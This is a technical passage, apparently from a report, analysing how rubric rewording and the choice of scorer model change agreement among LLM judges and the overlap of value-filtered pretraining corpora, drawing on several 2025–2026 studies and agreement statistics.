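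Subtracting the noise floor has a drawback, which the algebra makes plain. For one item, let p_k be the probability that the model gives the score k under one wording, and q_k the probability under the other. Two runs with different wordings match with probability Σ p_k q_k, and two runs with the same wording match, on average, with probability ½(Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²). The difference is

−½ Σ (p_k − q_k)².

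If a model always gives 4 under one wording and always 3 under the other, its agreement across wordings minus its agreement with itself is −1. If it gives 4 in 80% of runs under one wording and 50% under the other, and otherwise 3, the difference is only −0.09, although its average score has moved by 0.3 points. Noise therefore makes a model look insensitive to wording. On coherence, the small model Llama 3 8B agreed with itself every time, and its agreement fell by 33 percentage points, to 67%, when the rubric was reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement fell by only 5 percentage points, from 67% to 62%, but its decisions matched across wordings less often than Llama's. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any result where self-agreement is below 90%.

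A developer who wants to know how much two corpora will differ needs the total disagreement, including noise. Subtracting the noise leaves only the disagreement that comes from the wording.

Much of the coherence effect came from small moves on a five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced each rating to "4 or 5" or "1 to 3", the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. That is the same decision as a value filter with a cutoff of 4, so the 7.4 is the more relevant number. If two filters keep equally many documents and disagree about a fraction d of the corpus, half of the disagreements are documents that only one particular filter keeps, and the shared fraction is

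s = 1 − d/(2k),

where k is the kept share. Disagreement on 7.4% of documents leaves a shared fraction of 93% if each filter keeps half the corpus, and 63% if each keeps a tenth. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because a stricter filter usually has fewer documents near its cutoff and so fewer decisions to change. Both figures leave out the noise floor, which would lower them.

### Five prompts for one task

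*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests five wordings of each instruction, an original and four paraphrases by Claude 3 Opus, on up to 12 datasets with five scorer models. Three annotators compared the prompts in pairs and rated how far they required the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. The paraphrases shared few words with one another but scored 0.93 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

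The paper treats each of the five prompts as a rater and measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. As a baseline for random variation, five runs of an unchanged prompt reached a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. When the wording varied, the average kappa was much lower. The paper's text reports 0.24, but its results table averages 0.40, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

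Agreement also depended on the kind of question. The average kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer follows from the supplied evidence and 0.47 for whether it is correct. It was between 0.26 and 0.39 for yes/no questions about whether a chatbot's reply was interesting, specific, understandable or good overall. A rubric about respect has more in common with these dialogue questions than with the factual ones. Two filters that each keep 10% of documents would share 33% to 45% of what they keep at a kappa of 0.26 to 0.39, and 90% at the unchanged prompt's kappa of 0.89.

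Bellibatlu and colleagues found far smaller effects on their yes/no task. Their factuality items have a right answer, and their two wordings are very similar. Kappa also falls when one answer is much more common than the other, as "yes" may be when the question is whether a reply is understandable. The two studies suggest that rewording matters most where the criterion is loose.

Careful phrasing does not seem to prevent the disagreement. Prompts that were closer in meaning on the automatic measure did not agree more, and the best prompt differed from dataset to dataset. On three datasets with human ratings, the best prompt's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 above the original's. Two prompts can be about equally good on average and still disagree about individual items. A developer who checks a rubric only against human ratings would not see that disagreement.

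As a remedy, the paper scores each item under all five prompts and accepts a score only if more than half of the prompts give it. On the three datasets, the correlation with human ratings rose to between 0.55 and 0.63, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for a plain average of the five scores. But 41% of items scored on a scale had no majority, and the highest correlations exclude such items. A filter can't leave items out, because it has to decide on every document. When the paper used the average for items without a majority, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, better than plain averaging on only one dataset.

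Using five prompts also takes five times as many model calls. The paper trains a small classifier to predict when the first prompt's score will match the majority, and runs the other prompts only when it probably won't. This cuts the average from five calls to about two and reproduces 86% of the decisions made with all five prompts. The paper doesn't compare five prompts with one prompt run five times, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone.

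### A rubric in a different order

*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of each rubric for grading student essays and summaries. The original lists the score levels from best to worst. The reordered version uses the same text but lists the levels from worst to best. The reworded version keeps the original order but replaces, for example, "crystal clear and completely logical" with "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning".

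They measured how well the scores matched human graders' with quadratic weighted kappa. Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5, while the quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its distance. It can be written as

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) ÷ (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random).

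Suppose two scorers rate the same 100 documents from 1 to 5, and each gives every score to 20 documents. Pairing their scores at random would give an average squared difference of 4. If the scorers differ by one point on 24 documents and agree on the rest, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 − 0.24/4 = 0.94. If they differ by two points on those 24, QWK is 0.76. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 in both cases because it ignores the size of a disagreement.

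A high QWK does not guarantee a high overlap. If all 24 one-point differences are between 3 and 4, and the cutoff is 4, each filter keeps 40 documents and they share 28 of them, or 70%. If the differences are all between 1 and 2, the filters share all 40. QWK is 0.94 in both cases. In the coherence ratings of Bellibatlu and colleagues, where most disagreements were by one point, the median QWK across wordings was 0.82.

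Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the scorer model. With the original rubric, asking it directly to score essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection gave a QWK of 0.43 against human graders. AutoScore, a method that first extracts relevant evidence from the essay, reached 0.47. They report the results for the reordered and reworded rubrics only as a chart. They describe QWK as falling drastically for both methods under the reordered rubric, most of all on the ASAP 2.0 essays, and changing less regularly under the reworded one.

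Hong and colleagues' own method, RULERS, reached a QWK of 0.73 on the same essays with the original rubric and performed about as well with the reordered one. It converts the rubric once into a fixed checklist of 20 items, requires quotations from the text as evidence, and adjusts the scores to match the distribution of human grades. Its QWK was 0.26 without the adjustment and 0.70 without the fixed checklist. The adjustment explains only part of its lead over simple prompting, because adjusting the scores from simple prompting in the same way raised their QWK on these essays by 0.08, which was still 0.17 below that of RULERS.

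A fixed checklist ensures that every document is scored with the same instructions, but the wording of those instructions still depends on how the rubric was converted into a checklist. Hong and colleagues converted each rubric three times. For one summary dataset, all three checklists covered the same three criteria, but the number of items that called for a sentence-level quotation averaged 11.7 with a standard deviation of 7.2. Two developers who start from the same rubric could therefore end up with rather different checklists.

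The experiment also compares each version of the rubric only with human graders, not with the other versions. Two versions that each reach 0.5 agreement with the graders may agree with each other much more or much less than that.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made much smaller edits. They put typos into prominent words, inserted up to three extra line breaks, or replaced five verbs and adjectives with synonyms, such as "assess" for "evaluate" and "composed" for "written". They left the names of the criteria, such as "coherence", unchanged. Seven scorer models rated summaries, chatbot replies and generated images under the original prompt and the three edited ones.

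Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of each exam question. Choi and colleagues treat the rated text as the student and each version of the prompt as a question. The probability that text j gets a score of at least k under version p is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p (θ_j − β_pk))).

Here θ_j is the quality of text j, which is the same for all four versions. The threshold β_pk is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more under version p, and α_p is how sharply that version separates good texts from bad ones. If a filter keeps texts that score 4 or more, the formula with k = 4 gives the probability that it keeps a text. When α is 2 and θ is 1, raising the threshold β from 0.8 to 1.2 lowers that probability from 60% to 40%.

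In these terms, a change in leniency moves every threshold by the same amount, and a lower α makes the ordering of documents noisier.

Choi and colleagues summarise stability in one number. For each version of the prompt, they measure how much θ varies among texts that got the same score, then divide the standard deviation of this quantity across the four versions by its mean. They regard a result below 0.10 as acceptable. On the summaries, 11 of the 28 combinations of model and criterion scored 0.10 or less. GPT-4o scored 0.05 for relevance, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92 for factual consistency. On images, the results ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. More detailed instructions tended to improve stability on the dialogue data. Because the number pools all the edits, it cannot be used to tell whether typos, line breaks or synonyms caused the instability.

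The statistic also cannot substitute for a measure of overlap. Suppose a noiseless yes/no scorer has its threshold half a standard deviation above average quality under one wording and half a standard deviation below it under another. By symmetry, θ varies as much within scores under one wording as under the other, so the statistic is 0, its best value. Yet the filters keep 31% and 69% of the corpus, and their Jaccard index is only 0.45.

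### When two rubrics are the same

The four studies disagree about what a change in scores means. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* holds that instructions with the same meaning should produce the same judgements, so any difference is scorer error, which averaging over wordings should reduce. Choi and colleagues apply that principle only to their small edits. They hold that rewriting whole sentences or reordering a rubric "effectively constitute[s] a new measurement instrument", which needs its own reliability check. By that standard, nearly all the paraphrases in the other three experiments are new rubrics, and differences between their scores need not be scorer errors.

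If score differences caused by a rubric's wording are errors, a developer can reduce them and describe the filter by what it measures, such as "respect". If each wording is a separate measuring instrument, the exact text is part of the filter's definition, and a second team that paraphrases the rubric has built a different filter.

Reordering is the hardest case for Choi and colleagues' position. Hong and colleagues' reordered rubrics contain the same sentences as the originals, and no careful human grader would think that listing the worst score first changes what a good essay is. A model whose scores change greatly under reordering is making an error. A new reliability check would detect the error, but calling the reordered rubric a new instrument doesn't explain it.

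Replacing the word that names the criterion can change the criterion itself. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* pairs "Is the response understandable?" with a question about whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A person or a model could answer yes to the first and no to the second for a dense but correct explanation. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They confirmed that both wordings use the same answers in the same direction, but no independent rater judged whether the forty pairs ask for the same judgement. An earlier version of their benchmark contained a factuality prompt that reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement until they corrected it.

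If a paraphrase changes what the rubric asks, human scores should change too, so human ratings can help distinguish model error from a real change in the question. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ten annotators rated items using the same paraphrased instructions as the models. Their average agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.80, compared with 0.40 for the models. The paper also cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72. Rewording therefore affects people a little and models considerably more. This suggests that most of the models' instability in grading answers is error, though ten annotators are a small sample.

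Rewording is likely to change scores more when it replaces a value word. Suppose one rubric rates how "respectful" a text is and another how "kind". A judge's sentencing remarks that address the defendant formally and impose a long prison term are respectful without being especially kind. A charity appeal that calls its clients helpless little souls may be kind but is hardly respectful. A competent reader would score these documents differently under the two words. Repeating the runs would not remove the difference, because court documents would tend to score lower under "kind" and charity appeals lower under "respectful". Choi and colleagues' synonym test would never produce this case, because it leaves the criterion's name unchanged. The swap changes only one word, so the number of words changed is a poor guide to whether two rubrics are equivalent.

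A developer who only swaps "Rate" for "Score" or moves a line break has much better grounds for attributing any change in scores to the model than one who changes the value word.

A correlation between two wordings combines the difference in meaning with the scorer's noise, and psychologists have long separated the two with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904. If errors in different runs are independent,

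measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of wording A × reliability of wording B),

where a wording's reliability is the correlation between two runs that use it. Suppose noise-free ratings of respect and kindness would correlate at 0.8, and each wording has a reliability of 0.9. The measured correlation is then 0.72. Under the normal model, two filters that each keep 10% would share a little under half of their documents, against 56% for perfect scorers. Working backwards, a developer who measures 0.72 and knows both reliabilities can recover the 0.8. A result near 1 would mean that the two wordings rank documents in the same way apart from noise, which is a reasonable definition of equivalence for a filter that sets its cutoff by the kept share. With a fixed cutoff, the two wordings would need matching thresholds as well.

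Repeat runs at zero temperature can make a scorer look more reliable than it is. Llama 3 8B gave identical coherence ratings on every repeat, but changed a third of them when Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the prompt. A better noise floor would include edits that cannot change the meaning, such as extra line breaks or a reversed list of score levels. Any disagreement a paraphrase adds beyond that floor is more likely to reflect a real difference in what the rubric measures.

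### From graded answers to web pages

Most items in these experiments were short model-written summaries, chatbot replies and answers to questions. The closest to ordinary web text were the student essays used by Hong and colleagues and the passages in Bellibatlu and colleagues' relevance task, where the models chose between two passages instead of scoring one.

Nearly every answer can be graded for correctness and every summary for coherence, but many web pages have no bearing on a values rubric. A table of bolt sizes, for example, shows neither respect nor contempt for anyone. Under the invented Wording A, in which 3 means "neutral or mixed", a scorer would probably give the table a 3, and a filter with a cutoff of 4 would drop it. Wording B describes only the two ends of its scale, so a scorer could reasonably give a 5 to any page that slights nobody. If a fifth of the corpus consisted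 of such pages, this difference could move a fifth of the corpus across the cutoff. Setting the cutoff to keep a fixed share of pages would not help, because bolt tables scored 5 would displace pages that do show respect. The four experiments could hardly detect this effect, since they contain few items to which the criterion does not apply.

Long pages also mix material, such as a courteous article above forty contemptuous comments. A rubric that rates respect "throughout" the text would give that page a lower score than one that rates the text "overall". For a two-sentence chatbot reply, the choice between the two words makes little difference. The position of the instruction could also matter more for long pages. In one pair of relevance prompts from Bellibatlu and colleagues, the query starts 9% of the way into one prompt and 46% into the other. If a page runs to several thousand words,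 an instruction placed before it is much further from the point where the model gives its score than one placed after it.

To save money, developers may score items in ways that add noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that gave it items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. On coherence, the model's agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between the two, which is the apparent effect of rewording, shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 because the noise floor had risen so much. They tested one model this way and did not separate the effect of batching from that of the temperature. A developer who scores web pages in batches would need to measure the noise floor in the same setup, because a measurement from single calls could be far too low.

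## Experiments that change the scorer model

The four rewording experiments changed the instruction and kept the scorer model fixed. Other studies give the same texts and instruction to several models. Most of these studies test judgments of moral content, a task closer to value filtering than grading summaries is.

### Two models and 41,050 instruction files

Developers guide coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software, with instruction files stored alongside the code. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) measured how many of these files contain statements that match one of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, such as fairness, accountability and privacy. They ran two open models from different developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on every file with the same prompt at temperature zero. They divided each file into sections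 at its headings and counted a file as flagged if a model found a relevant statement in any section.

| First run | Files | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Both models flagged the file | 2,681 | 6.5% |
| Exactly one model flagged it | 2,762 | 6.7% |
| Neither model flagged it | 35,607 | 86.7% |
| Total | 41,050 | 100% |

The total is the number of files collected before the researchers removed 971 that were not in English.

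The two models gave the same answer on 38,288 files (93.3%), including 35,607 that neither flagged. At least one model flagged 5,443 files and both flagged 2,681, so the flagged sets have a Jaccard index of only 0.49. This is the overlap a developer would get by using the flags to select files. If the developer used them to remove files instead, both filters would keep 35,607 of the 38,369 files that at least one would keep, a Jaccard index of 0.93.

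Cohen's kappa is about 0.62 and barely depends on how the 2,762 disputed files divide between the models. The fraction of one model's flagged files that the other also flags depends much more on that division. If each model flagged 4,062 files, about a tenth of the total, that fraction is 66%, which under the normal model corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 between the underlying scores. If one model instead flagged all the disputed files, it would also have flagged every file the other did, and the whole difference could be due to leniency.

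Counting agreement by file also hides some disagreement. If one model flags a file for its second section and the other flags it for its ninth, the two still count as agreeing. The same can happen with a value filter that scores long pages in pieces and uses the worst piece's score.

### Either model or both

Three of the researchers then labelled 1,055 files by hand: 336 that both models had flagged, 338 that one had flagged and 381 that neither had. They used 93 of these files to revise the prompt and the other 962 to test it. The original prompt contained only the definitions of the principles. The first revision added examples of borderline cases, and the second added examples that separate one principle from another.

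Gao and colleagues compared two rules for combining the two models' flags. The either-model rule counts a file as relevant if at least one model flags it, and the both-models rule counts it only if both do. The table gives each rule's precision and recall against the human labels, weighted so that the sample represents the whole corpus.

| Prompt | Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
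| Original | Either model | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Original | Both models | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| First revision | Either model | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| First revision | Both models | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Second revision | Either model | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Second revision | Both models | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The both-models rule was rarely wrong about a file it flagged, but it missed many relevant ones, so the researchers adopted the either-model rule.

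Under the either-model rule, the original prompt's recall was 0.86 on the 962 test files but 0.35 when weighted to the corpus. Recall fell because many of the hand-labelled files that neither model flagged were relevant, and each of these files represents about 93 others. A test set that over-represents flagged files therefore understates how often both models miss the same relevant files.

The counts allow a rough estimate of how many such errors there were. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and checking how many tagged fish turn up in a second. If the two models missed relevant files independently of each other, the same method gives at most 4,062 × 4,062 ÷ 2,681, or about 6,150, relevant files, of which both models would have missed only about 700. The human labels imply roughly 15,000 relevant files, nearly 10,000 of which neither model flagged, so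 the two models missed the same files far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

When the researchers added examples to the prompt, the either-model rule's recall rose from 0.35 to 0.90 with the same two models, so training is probably not the main reason for the low recall. Without the examples, both models applied the definitions more narrowly than the human labellers did. Two scorers given the same vague rubric can therefore agree with each other and still miss most of what its author meant to include.

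Agreement with the human labellers also varied by principle. With the final prompt, the F1 score for assigning a section to the right principle was 0.96 for accountability and 0.92 for fairness, which in these files mostly meant accessibility and translation. It was 0.68 for human-centred values, which cover respect for rights, diversity and autonomy. Of the eight principles, this is the closest to a rubric about respect. Under the first revised prompt, the human labellers had accepted only a quarter of the sections that the models assigned to it.

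### Five models looking for moral pressure

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) collects short German passages from newspapers, parliamentary debates, books and online discussions. It defines moralizing as invoking a moral value to support a demand. A call to give up meat because animals suffer counts, but a neutral report on child poverty does not. The researchers gave the test passages to five models under seven prompts, for a total of 35 yes/no answers per passage.

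For a closer comparison with people, they chose 150 passages and had three researchers and two student assistants judge them from the same instructions as the models. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa and with PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. Ordinary kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs. PABAK sets chance agreement at one half for any yes/no question, so for two raters

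PABAK = 2 × (share of items on which they agree) − 1.

For the two models in the study of instruction files, PABAK would be 0.87, compared with a kappa of 0.62 and a Jaccard index of 0.49. PABAK is only raw agreement on a different scale, so it is a poor guide to overlap when one answer is rare. On Becker and colleagues' 150 passages, about half of which were moralizations, Fleiss' kappa was on average only one or two points lower than PABAK.

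The models agreed with one another about as much as people did. The researchers, who had worked on the project for more than a year, agreed with one another most. The models agreed more with the student assistants than with the researchers.

Models and people differed most in how readily they called a passage moralizing. The models applied the label to 59% of the passages, the researchers to 38% and the students to 23–24%. If a filter removed every passage labelled moralizing, the sets removed using the models' and the researchers' labels would have a Jaccard index of at most 0.64, even if the models flagged every passage that the researchers did. For 41% of the passages, at least four in five of the 35 model-and-prompt combinations agreed that the passage was moralizing, and for 24% at least four in five agreed that it was not. For the remaining third or so, the label depended heavily on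 the choice of model and prompt.

The two weakest classifiers, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small, gave the most consistent answers across prompts, possibly because they reacted to single words in a passage however the prompt was worded. Becker and colleagues found that these two models more often flagged neutral passages containing words such as "duty" or "responsibility", including historical accounts of war. A developer who chose a scorer for its stability under paraphrase might therefore choose one that removes neutral historical text.

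The results on the full test set complicate this finding. The table gives each model's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the moralizing and the non-moralizing passages.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Lowest of six detailed prompts | Highest of six detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A (Cohere) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
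| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small (Mistral) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The F1 scores of the two supposedly consistent models varied most across the detailed prompts. Claude's accuracy rose from 39% under the minimal prompt to 71% under the best one, so at least 32% of its answers must have changed. Both results can be true if the stronger models changed even more answers but the gains and losses cancelled out, or if the 150 passages differ from the rest of the test set.

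### Five models rating moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory is a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) had five models rate 1,895 moral dilemmas on six of these kinds, from −2 to +2 (*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*). The dilemmas came from an English-language Reddit forum and a Chinese benchmark, and each appeared in both languages. Of these studies, this one is the closest to a value filter's five-point rubric.

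They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (average squared difference between ratings of the same text) ÷ (average squared difference between ratings drawn from all texts).

An alpha of 1 means identical ratings, and 0 means that ratings of the same text differ as much as ratings of texts picked at random. Alpha was 0.72 for care and harm and 0.44 for purity, with a mean of 0.55. If alpha were a correlation between normally distributed scores, two filters that each kept the top tenth of documents would share a little under half of their selections at an alpha of 0.72 and less than 30% at 0.44.

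The study's other agreement figures look much better. Between 74% and 78% of ratings were identical to the median of the five models' ratings, and 95–97% were within one point of it. But each model's own ratings help determine that median. If five models rate a story −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median is 0, so two ratings match it and all five are within one point of it. Yet only two of the ten pairs of models gave identical ratings, and two pairs are two points apart.

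Two authors also rated 40 cases without seeing the models' ratings. They chose many cases on which the models had disagreed, so agreement should be lower than for typical stories. Weighted kappa here penalizes a disagreement in proportion to its size.

| Foundation | Alpha among five models, all stories | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between people and models' median | People and median within one point |
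|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 78% |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 85% |
| Proportionality | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Loyalty | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 93% |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 88% |

For proportionality, the human ratings and the models' median rating were within one point of each other on 83% of cases, but they agreed no more than chance would predict. When most ratings fall in a narrow range, nearly any two raters will be within one point of each other. Agreement within one point is therefore of little use to a developer whose cutoff separates neighbouring scores.

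The three foundations on which the two people agreed best are also the three on which the models agreed best. Li and colleagues conclude that some foundations are hard for anyone to rate consistently. If so, replacing the scorer would change a corpus filtered for purity much more than one filtered for avoiding harm, even if the two rubrics were equally well written.

### Same verdict, different reasons

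Two scorers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and seven models judged 500 short moral scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, with three people judging each scenario. For three of the benchmark's five parts, the people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list.

Three models from the leading commercial developers matched the majority human verdict on 88–89% of items. Any two of these models agreed on 91% of items on average, compared with 88% for two people.

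The judges' reasons matched much less closely. For everyday wrongdoing, judges could choose several principles from a list of ten that included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues compared the chosen sets with the Jaccard index.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two leading models | Two smaller open models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
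| Principles, duties and excuses (Jaccard) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails (agreement) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair (agreement) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

In one scenario, a driver at a toll booth claims not to have to pay because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called the theft irrelevant to the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong". Across the items on duties and excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, and the models chose "morally wrong" for more than half of the items.

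A scorer's reason for giving a score affects how it will treat other pages. A model that reacts to how morally charged a situation is could give a low score to a sober newspaper report of a car theft, while a reader who judges the page by how the writer treats people would not. Agreement on a few hundred short scenarios would not reveal that difference if few of them separate the two reasons. The false alarms that Becker and colleagues found in passages about war suggest that the problem also occurs outside benchmarks.

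The five human annotators in this comparison had a similar Central European background, so two of them may agree more than two people picked at random would. The list of principles also offers several reasonable answers for most scenarios. A low index is therefore weak evidence of error, but it shows that the two judges described the same case in different terms.

### Models that annotate pretraining data

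Developers of corpus filters mostly measure agreement between a small model and the larger one it imitates. In *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.3-70B scored 500,000 documents from the SlimPajama corpus on four qualities, giving up to five points for each. The researchers then trained a small classifier for each quality, with F1 scores of 0.92 for professionalism, 0.90 for reasoning, 0.88 for cleanliness and 0.87 for readability. These scores measure how well each classifier learned Llama's labels, so a team using a different scorer could get equally high F1 scores and still end up with a quite different corpus.

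Distillation adds to the disagreement between scorers. Suppose two scorers' ratings correlate at 0.88, the figure implied by the study of instruction files, and each team's classifier correlates at 0.9 with its own scorer. If the classifiers' errors are independent, their scores correlate at 0.88 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71. Two filters that each keep a tenth of the corpus would then share about 48% of their documents, compared with about 66% if the scorers had rated every page directly. Classifiers trained from the same small model may make similar errors, and the filters would then overlap more.

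The agreement score that Idahl and colleagues report for their best small model comes closer to a comparison of scorers, since its reference is a separate model. The score is a weighted average over 17 properties:

overall = (11 × mean QWK + 1 × F1 + 5 × mean Jaccard index) ÷ 17.

The 11 properties measured by QWK have ordered levels, such as content quality and content safety. The F1 score covers the presence of personal information, and the other five properties allow several labels at once. Content safety, the property most like a value score, counts for one seventeenth of the overall score, so a fall in its QWK from 0.8 to 0.3 would lower the overall score by only 0.03. A developer who wants to filter on one property needs the figure for that property and the number of documents at its cutoff.

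The general-purpose models in the same comparison performed worse with the small model's short prompt of about 800 tokens than with the full rubric of about 14,000. Like the revised prompts for instruction files, the full rubric seems to have brought different models closer to one standard.

Some scorers refuse to score certain pages. Idahl and colleagues found that the content filters on commercial models sometimes refused to annotate problematic documents, so they labelled a small number by hand. Refusals are most likely for the pages a value rubric would rate worst. A developer must decide whether a refused page counts as failing or goes to another scorer. Two filters with the same rubric could differ on these pages because their providers' policies differ, even if the models would have given the same ratings.

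### Model effects and wording effects in the same study

Three of the studies varied both the model and the instruction, although none used a plain paraphrase.

For the instruction files, revising the prompts had a larger effect than changing the model. Under the either-model rule, the two models flagged 5,443 of 41,050 files (13%) with the original prompt and 15,808 of 40,079 (39%) with the final prompt. The Jaccard index of these two sets is therefore at most 5,443 ÷ 15,808, or 0.34, which it would reach only if every file flagged the first time was flagged again. Swapping one model for the other under the original prompt gave an index of 0.49.

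The revised prompts also brought the models closer together. The number of files that a rule flags is proportional to its recall divided by its precision, so the precision and recall figures give an estimate of the Jaccard index between the models:

J = (recall ÷ precision under the both-models rule) ÷ (recall ÷ precision under the either-model rule).

This gives 0.48 for the original prompt, close to the counted 0.49, and about 0.57 and 0.71 for the two revisions. These estimates come from a small sample, and most of the increase would be expected from flagging more files. Under the normal model with the correlation fixed at 0.88, the index would rise to about 0.65 if each scorer flagged a third of the corpus instead of a tenth.

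In the study of moralizing passages, the choice of prompt affected macro F1 slightly more than the choice of model when the minimal prompt was included. A model's F1 differed by 0.20 on average between its best and worst prompts, while F1 under a given prompt differed by 0.17 on average between the best and worst models. Among the six detailed prompts alone, the average gaps were 0.08 between prompts and 0.16 between models, so the choice of model mattered about twice as much. F1 measures agreement with human labels, so these gaps don't directly show how many documents two filters would both select.

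Li and colleagues asked 13 models who was in the wrong in the same moral dilemmas. They also told nine of the models to reason in English or in Chinese, which changed the instruction but not the dilemma. This shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average. The models differed more from one another, with condemnation rates 2 to 39 points below the human rate for all but one model on one of the two datasets.

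Eight models judged the Reddit dilemmas in both reasoning languages, and their verdicts differed between languages in 2,518 of 13,017 pairs (19%). In 1,710 of those pairs, the model condemned the writer only when it reasoned in English, and in the other 808 only when it reasoned in Chinese. Because these changes partly cancel out, the total number of condemnations differed by only 902, or 7% of pairs. A developer who compared only the shares of documents kept under two prompts would likewise miss most of the changes in individual verdicts.

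These results suggest that a large change to the rubric's content can matter more than a change of model, and that a change of model matters more than most changes among detailed prompts. Paraphrases have smaller effects, unless they replace the word that names the value. The effect of rewording also depends on the model, since some of the models Bellibatlu and colleagues tested were far more sensitive to it than others.

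### Agreement that comes from shared bias

Models from different developers learn from much of the same web text, and developers often train one model on another's output. Two scorers may therefore agree because they make the same mistakes. To see what that does to a filter, suppose that each model's score for a document is the sum of three independent parts:

score = quality + shared error + own error.

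Quality here means what the rubric's author wanted to measure. All the models make the shared error, and each also makes an independent error of its own. Two hypothetical cases have the same correlation between models.

| | No shared error | Large shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality, shared error, own error | 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Correlation between two models | 0.75 | 0.75 |
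| Correlation of one model with quality | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of a five-model average with quality | 0.97 | 0.79 |

In both cases, two filters that each keep a tenth of the corpus share about half of their documents. However, one model's filter would share 64% of its documents with an ideal quality filter in the first case and 47% in the second. Averaging the scores of five models would raise these figures to about 82% and 55%. The gain is smaller in the second case because averaging removes only the errors that the models make separately.

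The data on reasons fit the second case better. If models judged by the same standard as people but with less noise, a person and a model would agree more often than two people do. For everyday wrongdoing, the overlap between a person's principles and a model's was 0.35, lower than the 0.42 between two people. Models in both groups still overlapped more with one another than people did. Part of the models' greater consistency therefore comes from something people do not share, such as a preference for "respect" over promise-keeping and honesty.

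The models' verdicts on moral dilemmas also lean toward leniency. Twelve of 13 models gave fewer condemning verdicts than Reddit's users did, and all 13 gave fewer than appear in the Chinese benchmark's labels. Part of this gap may exist because people who vote on blame in an online forum are harsher than most. But if a value filter rated how well the writer of a story behaved, swapping one of these models for another would usually leave some of the same leniency.

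Li and colleagues argue that shared bias does not explain the agreement among their five annotator models. They reason that shared bias should make the models agree closely with one another and differ from people in the same way. But the models varied widely in how well they matched the two human raters. On purity, kappa with the human average ranged from −0.05 for OpenAI's o4-mini to 0.62 for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash.

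This rules out the possibility that the models make nearly identical errors, but they can still share some errors while each makes others of its own. In one case from the Chinese benchmark, the human raters scored purity −2, while at least three of the five models gave it +2, the highest possible score. The evidence is too limited to show how common such cases are, because it comes from 40 deliberately difficult cases and two human raters who wrote the study.

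Idahl and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own evaluation. They trained their small models on labels from several leading models and tested them against another leading model, so high agreement could hide errors that all the models share. They also cite research finding that language models give higher ratings to text that resembles their own output. If that holds for web pages, a value filter might favour machine-written text, and a second scorer with the same bias would agree with it.

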